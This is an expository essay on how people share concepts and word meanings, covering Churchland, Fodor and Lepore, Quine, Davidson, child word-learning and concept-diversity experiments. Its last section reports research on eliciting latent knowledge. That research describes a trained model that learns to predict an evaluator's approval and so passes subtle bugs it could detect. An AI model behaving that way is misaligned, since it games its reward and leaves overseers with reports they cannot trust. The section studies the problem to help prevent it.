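Paul Churchland argues that people need only similar concepts, not identical ones. He treats a concept as a position or region in a space whose dimensions are features. For example, a face might have a position in a space with dimensions for nose width, the distance between the eyes, and perhaps twenty other features. Two people's concepts are similar if their positions are similar.

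Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that we can compare positions only if the spaces have the same dimensions. If Alice's dimensions are nose width and eye distance, and Bob's are a person's weight and age, it is meaningless to say that a face has the same position in both. To show that one of her dimensions is the same as one of his, we would have to know that they have the same content, but Churchland meant similarity to replace sameness of content.

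Laakso and Cottrell reply that we can compare distances without identifying the dimensions. They show two networks the same set of inputs and, within each network, measure the distance between the activity patterns that each pair of inputs produces. They then measure the networks' similarity as the correlation between the two lists of distances. This works even if one network has three internal units and the other has ten.

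Laakso and Cottrell tested the measure on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five categories. Different networks received the samples in different formats, much as different species have different sense organs. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same format, and above 0.8 between networks with any two of three related formats. In the fourth format, a network received only a sample's number in a list sorted by colour. A second experiment compared this kind of format with ordinary measurements of light, and the correlation was only about 0.3. They think this was probably because training was shorter. Even so, the result is weak for the comparison that matters most, since two of the three related formats were almost perfectly correlated before any training. They published a fuller version of the work in 2000.

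Churchland called the method a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, respond that it compares the wrong spaces, because the dimensions of a network's activity are neurons, while the dimensions in Churchland's theory are features such as nose width. Even if two brains are in similar states, we need a further argument that the states have similar contents. For that argument, Laakso and Cottrell rely on Churchland's own theory that distances between states of activity capture their meaning. This answers the objection about dimensions if we accept his theory, but they give no independent reason to accept it.

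Fodor and Lepore also argue that fitting one space inside another doesn't preserve concepts. Suppose Alice places rocks by hardness, colour and weight. Bob places them the same way but adds a dimension for being alive, and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock are hardly alike, although they agree on all three of Alice's dimensions. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that we compare the part of the space that both people share. It is weaker against Laakso and Cottrell, who correlate the distances between things in each person's full space. Bob's opinion would change his distance between rocks and turtles and lower the correlation.

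Their measure can also be low when two variables are isomorphic and the translation between them is simple. For example, Alice thinks in probabilities and Clara thinks in odds. For coins with biases of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the distances between Alice's numbers are 0.4, 0.09 and 0.49. Clara's numbers for the same coins are 1, 9 and 99, with distances of 8, 90 and 98. The correlation between the two lists of distances is about −0.2.

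Correlation can also be high when one network lacks a concept that the other has. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that learned to compute both an easy feature and a hard one without errors. The easy feature accounted for more than half of the variation in the network's activity, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. This network therefore scored as very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature, on a measure closely related to correlation.

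Fodor and Lepore object, more basically, that similar content can't replace identical content. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "He is dead" is false of someone in a coma. Imitation diamonds are similar to diamonds, but a person who wants a diamond may not want an imitation. Any two things are similar in some respect, and which respect matters depends on the case.

### Alice's bias and Bob's count

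On a strict view, Alice's bias and Bob's count are either the same concept or different ones. If all of a person's beliefs about something help determine their concept of it, the two are different. But Alice changes her expectations after every flip, so her concept of bias would change each time too. A more plausible strict view counts only a few central inferences, such as that the bias stays the same from flip to flip. Bob's count changes, so he lacks her concept. This explains why he has nothing to say about bending the coin, but it relies on a distinction between central inferences and ordinary beliefs, which Quine rejected.

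If similarity comes in degrees, the answer depends on what we compare. After four flips, Alice's best estimate of the bias is the number of heads balls in Bob's urn divided by six. Her estimate rises in equal steps as his count does, so Laakso and Cottrell's correlation is exactly 1. But if we compare urns after different numbers of flips, Bob's counts can be far apart while Alice's estimates are the same. For example, her estimate is 2/3 both for an urn with 4 heads balls and 2 tails balls and for one with 40 and 20. Including her uncertainty, which is about 0.18 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, would also change the comparison. The measure doesn't determine which numbers to include or how much similarity is enough.

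A third view is that two concepts are the same only relative to a purpose. Alice's bias and Bob's count are interchangeable for betting on flips, but not for predicting what will happen when someone bends the coin. This view accepts Fodor and Lepore's point that similarity is always similarity in some respect, and adds that the purpose determines which respect matters. It fits the evidence from networks best, since a map that can predict a network's answers may not be able to predict what the network will learn next.

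It is harder to reconcile with Frege's requirement. Suppose Bob has watched different flips and denies Alice's claim that the coin favours heads. If they are gamblers, he contradicts her in every way that matters, because one of them will accept bets that the other refuses. If they are engineers trying to straighten a bent coin, Alice has made a claim about the coin itself, and it isn't clear that Bob has denied it. Frege would insist that whether two people contradict each other can't depend on their purposes.

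## How do speakers come to use a word for the same thing?

Even if every variable in Alice's model has a match in Bob's, he still has to work out which variable she means by a word he hasn't heard before. Children and travellers often do this using only what speakers say and what is happening around them.

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) describes the hardest case, in which a linguist visits people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, she asks "Gavagai?" on various occasions. Suppose people agree whenever a rabbit is in view and never otherwise. She then knows when to say "Gavagai", but not whether it refers to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts, or brief stages in a rabbit's life, because all three are in view on the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points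 at a rabbit also points at one of its parts and a stage of its life.

The translator could point to a rabbit in the morning and again in the evening, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. A yes would suggest that the word refers to a lasting animal rather than a stage of one, since the morning and evening stages are different. But first she has to translate "the same". According to the encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman*, another translation that fits the evidence makes her question ask whether this rabbit stage belongs to the same series as the earlier one. The answer to that is also yes, so it doesn't settle what the word refers to.

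In practice the linguist assumes that the speakers are like her, with a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. Quine argues that she brings this assumption with her rather than learning it from what they do. Philosophers still dispute whether strange readings like "rabbit stage" work for a whole language. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) mentions both counterexamples by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor and later attempts to repair Quine's argument.

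### Do they observe the same things?

The linguist also assumes that she and the speakers observe the same things. The theorems about translation assume this too, since they start from observables that both agents can see. But it is harder than it seems to say what two people both observe when they watch a rabbit.

Quine based his answer on the activity of the sense organs. He defined a sentence's stimulus meaning for a person as the stimulations that would make that person agree to it and those that would make them disagree. A stimulation is a pattern of firing in the person's own sensory receptors. Alice and Bob can't share a stimulation, because they have separate receptors and no two people's receptors are arranged the same way. This problem bothered Quine for thirty years, according to *Quine, Publicity, and Pre-Established Harmony* (Kemp, 2017).

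Donald Davidson proposed in 1988 that the meanings of words depend on objects and events outside the body. He called this a distal theory of meaning, and he called Quine's theory, in which meaning depends on sensory stimulation, a proximal one. Suppose a man's senses work so differently that a warthog produces in him the pattern of stimulation that a rabbit produces in us. He says "Gavagai" whenever a warthog trots by. If stimulation determines meaning, he is saying that there is a rabbit, and he is wrong every time. It seems more sensible to translate his word as "warthog".

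Bergström argues in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism* that the distal theory is less clear than it sounds. The causes of an utterance stretch back long before the rabbit appeared, so Davidson has to say which of them determines its meaning. He picks the cause that stands out for both the speaker and the interpreter. Bergström also objects that yesterday's rain and today's rain are different events, so "It's raining" seems to change its meaning each time it rains. Davidson could reply that only the kind of event matters. He would then have to say which kind, but choosing between kinds, such as rabbits and rabbit stages, was the problem the linguist started with.

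Quine rejected the proposal for two other reasons. He wanted to explain how people get from stimulation to talk of rabbits, so he couldn't begin with the rabbits. And a sentence like "It's cold" has no object to serve as the common cause, while he found the idea of a shared situation too vague. (The two philosophers may have been closer than this suggests, since Quine also wrote that "my position in semantics is as distal as his".)

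In the 1990s Quine gave his own answer, which he called "pre-established harmony" after an idea of Leibniz's. Suppose Alice and Bob both see a rabbit on two occasions, and Alice's two stimulations are similar by the standards of her brain. Harmony requires only that Bob's two stimulations also be similar by the standards of his brain. They needn't resemble Alice's. If this holds for most events, Alice and Bob will group the same things together, and he can learn "rabbit" from her. Quine thought natural selection explains the harmony, because people have similar needs and evolved in a shared environment.

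This compares relations, as the matching of colour ratings does, but it is easier because we can use outside events to pair Alice's stimulations with Bob's. It also suggests that the theorems should take outside events as observables. If X1 is the appearance of a rabbit rather than a pattern of firing, both agents can give it a probability. But each has to infer the rabbit from their own senses, so X1 is already something like a latent, and the agreement that the theorems start from is partly an agreement about latents.

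### Belief and meaning together

Even if the linguist and the speakers see the same rabbit, what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives the example of a friend who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in the position of the smaller one. The friend may have misjudged where that mast is, or may use "yawl" for ketches. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely.

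Davidson calls the general problem radical interpretation. The interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true, and when, but has to work out both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes. Different combinations of meanings and beliefs could fit the same evidence. Davidson solves this by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. As far as possible, the interpreter translates each sentence by one that is true when the speaker accepts it. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, although Davidson says it isn't optional, because an interpreter couldn't begin without it.

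The principle of charity allows an interpreter to attribute mistakes to a speaker if the interpreter can explain them. Suppose a man says "Gavagai" at 99 rabbits and at one hare in poor light. The interpreter can translate the word as "rabbit" and count the hare as a mistake, since anyone might mistake a hare for a rabbit in poor light. "Rabbit" is also simpler than "rabbit, or hare in poor light", which would make the man right every time.

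If Alice knows that Bob makes the same predictions as she does, she knows most of what he believes and mainly has to work out what he means by his words. When Dan put the coin's "bias" at 0.3 and Alice put it at 0.7, she could have concluded that he expected more tails than she did. But if she knows that he predicts every flip as she does, she can conclude that he uses the word differently.

But charity doesn't determine whether a speaker's word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, because one is in view exactly when the other is. Davidson accepted this. He thought interpreters who know when a speaker's sentences are true know enough to understand the speaker.

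### A language nobody could translate

Davidson uses the same ideas to argue against the possibility of a completely alien conceptual scheme, or system of concepts. He assumes that two people have different schemes only if nobody could translate between their languages. He asks what would make an activity a language if nobody could translate it.

Davidson argues that we can't make sense of an untranslatable conceptual scheme, whether schemes are supposed to organise the world or to fit experience. Organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and a language that arranges familiar things must be a good deal like ours. A theory that fits all possible experience is, according to Davidson, simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true yet untranslatable. He argues that we can't understand this because our idea of truth in another language depends on translation. The logician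 Alfred Tarski, for example, required a theory of truth for German to imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where "snow is white" translates the German sentence.

A go-between wouldn't help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and the Saturnians tell us they can translate Plutonian. We would then have reason to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnians correctly.

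If only part of a language can't be translated, the interpreter can describe the failure as a difference in concepts or in beliefs, and no evidence forces the choice. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others have concepts radically different from ours. But he denies that this shows everyone shares a single conceptual scheme.

This doesn't conflict with the theorems about latents that fail to translate, because an agent can understand what another's variable is and still lack the information to compute its value. In the process with two equally economical hidden generators, neither generator's state determines the other's. But a few sentences of English describe both generators, so Davidson wouldn't count them as different schemes.

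Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that Davidson makes reality depend on what we can understand. If no human ever developed beyond the mental age of nine, nobody could understand general relativity, and a philosopher among them could use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that there were no truths beyond their reach. There may be beings who are to us as we are to these nine-year-olds. Davidson could correctly answer that we would share a great deal with the nine-year-olds, so translation would fail only in part, but the part they couldn't translate would include our best physics. Nagel's example therefore doesn't refute Davidson's case against total failure of translation, but it makes that case less reassuring. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, goes further and argues that Davidson's own work illustrates a way to keep the distinction between a scheme and its content.

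### How children narrow their guesses

Children learn words without a theory of interpretation, often from only a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, show why this is surprising by counting possible meanings. Suppose a child can notice ten yes-or-no features, which distinguish 1,024 kinds of thing. A word could apply to any collection of these kinds, so it has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible meanings. If the child considers them all equally likely, each example rules out only half of those that remain, and the child needs an example of every kind to find the right one. With a million features, the child would need far more examples than there are atoms in the universe. Children must therefore regard most of these meanings as very unlikely from the start.

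Psychologists have found some of the biases responsible. In 1984 Ellen Markman and Jean Hutchinson showed four- and five-year-olds a picture of something, such as a cow, and asked them to "find another one". The children could choose something of the same general kind, such as a pig, or something that goes with a cow, such as milk. They chose the thing of the same kind only about a quarter of the time. When the experimenters gave the first picture a made-up name and asked for another thing with that name, the children chose the thing of the same kind about two thirds of the time. So children seem to expect a word to cover things of one kind, even though they are also interested in how things go together.

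A 1988 study by Markman and Gwyn Wachtel is closer to Quine's puzzle. Young children saw a picture, heard a new word, and had to say whether the word meant the whole object or one part of it. They usually chose the whole object if it was unfamiliar, but chose the part more than half the time if they already had a word for the object. Children seem to assume that a new word names a whole object unless they already have a name for it.

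Quine could point out that "the whole thing" is another phrase the children had to learn and we have to interpret. The experiments explain how people agree on a meaning, but they don't show that only one meaning fits the evidence. Two learners with the same biases will make the same guess from the same examples, while an animal or a machine with different biases might guess something else.

### Words for natural latents

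Wentworth and Lorell suggest that children first find structure in what they see and then attach words to it. A word's possible meanings would be natural latents, which are guaranteed to be translatable between agents who make the same predictions.

They test part of this idea on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. A standard program sorts the flowers into clusters by the length and width of their petals and sepals. Two runs from different starting points stand for Alice and Bob. In each run's model, the four measurements are independent within a cluster, so the cluster label is a mediator. Any three of the measurements are also nearly always enough to recover the label. If the two runs made the same predictions, the theorem would limit the uncertainty about one run's label given the other's to 0.37 bits in one direction and 0.44 in the other. The actual uncertainty is 0.22 bits, compared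 with about 1.57 bits when the other run's label is unknown.

When clusters match this well, one example is usually enough to teach a word. Someone points at a flower and names it, and the listener attaches the name to that flower's cluster. But the two runs don't make exactly the same predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to adjust the bound for the difference.

Their sketch for everyday words starts from a rigid object such as a teacup. Its shape stays constant, so an observer can work it out from any single moment. All its particles share its path, so an observer who knows the shape can work out the path from any one particle. The shape is therefore roughly a natural latent over moments, and the path is roughly a natural latent over particles. Nouns like "teacup" would then refer to clusters of shapes, and verbs like "fall" to clusters of paths.

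This sketch doesn't specify which features to use when comparing shapes, and it handles only one object at a time. It also doesn't cover adjectives or soft things like bread. A follow-up post, *Interoperable High Level Structures*, still leaves open which variables to look for natural latents over and what to attach words to.

In the discussion of the 2024 post, Steven Byrnes doubted that one can describe what words mean without describing the human brain. "Contaminate", for example, implies someone with preferences, and "climbing the corporate ladder" relies on an analogy that people find natural. Wentworth largely accepted this for analogies and words that involve human values, but thought words like "behind" depend less on how humans learn. Even for simple nouns, natural latents wouldn't settle Quine's question, because they can't separate variables that always go together.

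### Different concepts of a penguin

If shared biases and surroundings lead everyone to the same concepts, people should agree about common animals. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,799 people in the United States. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases. They also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

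For each word, the researchers sorted people into groups with similar patterns of answers. Their method adds a group only if it explains the answers well enough, given how often people contradict themselves. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people belong to the same group was 14 to 70 per cent for the animals and 13 to 33 per cent for the politicians. The sample probably missed some rare groups, and Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

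People were mostly unaware of this. They guessed on average that about two thirds of the others would give the same answer as they did, whether the actual share was almost zero or nearly 80 per cent. Their estimates rose only for the questions on which almost everyone agreed.

In a second experiment, a thousand people instead said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two animals or two politicians. The method found between 6 and 11 groups for each animal and between 6 and 16 for each politician. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but disagreed about whether they are graceful.

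The groups may not all reflect different concepts of the animal. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may mean different things by "graceful". A penguin is like a chicken in some ways and like a whale in others, and participants may have chosen one kind of similarity at the start and kept to it. They gave both answers in the same session, so their consistency doesn't show that they would answer the same way a month later. But more questions might have revealed more groups.

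The results also provide little evidence about reference. People who disagree about what a penguin most resembles can still pick out the same birds at the zoo. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021) argues that speakers can coordinate without conceptual agreement, and cites evidence that brain damage can impair one kind of competence with words and leave another intact. The experiments do undermine the assumption that people who use a word without trouble must share a detailed concept. Differences can go unnoticed because ordinary conversation doesn't test concepts in as much detail as the experiments' 36 questions.

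### A machine that answers in our words

Suppose one of the speakers is a machine that people have trained to answer their questions. They want it to report what it believes, including about things they can't check. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting it to do this "eliciting latent knowledge". "Latent" here means hidden from the people asking the questions, whether or not the machine can observe it.

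*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that labels computer code correct or incorrect. An engineer checks the code and rewards the machine for each label that matches the engineer's own judgment. Suppose the engineer judges 1,000 pieces of code and is right about all of them. A capable machine that reports its own assessment of the code earns every reward. The paper calls a machine that instead predicts the engineer's judgment an evaluation simulator, and it earns every reward too. The two machines give different answers only when a flaw is too subtle for the engineer to notice. The evaluation simulator then labels the code correct, while the other machine labels it incorrect.

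Predictable mistakes by the engineer make the problem worse. Suppose the engineer always overlooks bugs that appear only in leap years, and 50 of the 1,000 pieces contain such a bug. The honest machine now scores 950 and the simulator 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem for each case. They define a machine's honest answer as the most probable one under its own model, given what it observes. An honest answer can be false, as when a referee trusts a mistaken linesman. They show that the honest answer is also the true one for a sufficiently capable machine with enough information, so one might hope to produce honesty by rewarding true answers.

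The first theorem is that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the machine can learn to predict, every machine that earns the most reward possible is an evaluation simulator. The second covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In training, the true answer and this evaluator's answer are always the same, so the rewards can't favour the goal of giving one over the goal of giving the other. If the training method also has no preference among the machines that do best in training, it may produce the simulator.

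The second theorem doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. A training method might still favour honesty, for example because simulating the engineer takes more computation than checking the code. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look at the machine's internal variables as well as its answers, which Friedl and colleagues suggest trying.

They also assume that the machine's model contains the same variables as the world it is asked about, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Even if the linguist's work is finished in this way, the machine may still learn to give the engineer's answer. They leave open what an honest answer would be if a question were about something with no counterpart in the machine's model.

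If we drop the assumption about reference, the simulator may not be dishonest. Perhaps it uses "correct" to mean "what the engineer would approve", just as Davidson's friend may use "yawl" for ketches. The principle of charity favours this reading, because it makes the simulator right in nearly every case. We can't tell from its answers in training which meaning it uses, because the engineer approved exactly the code that was correct.
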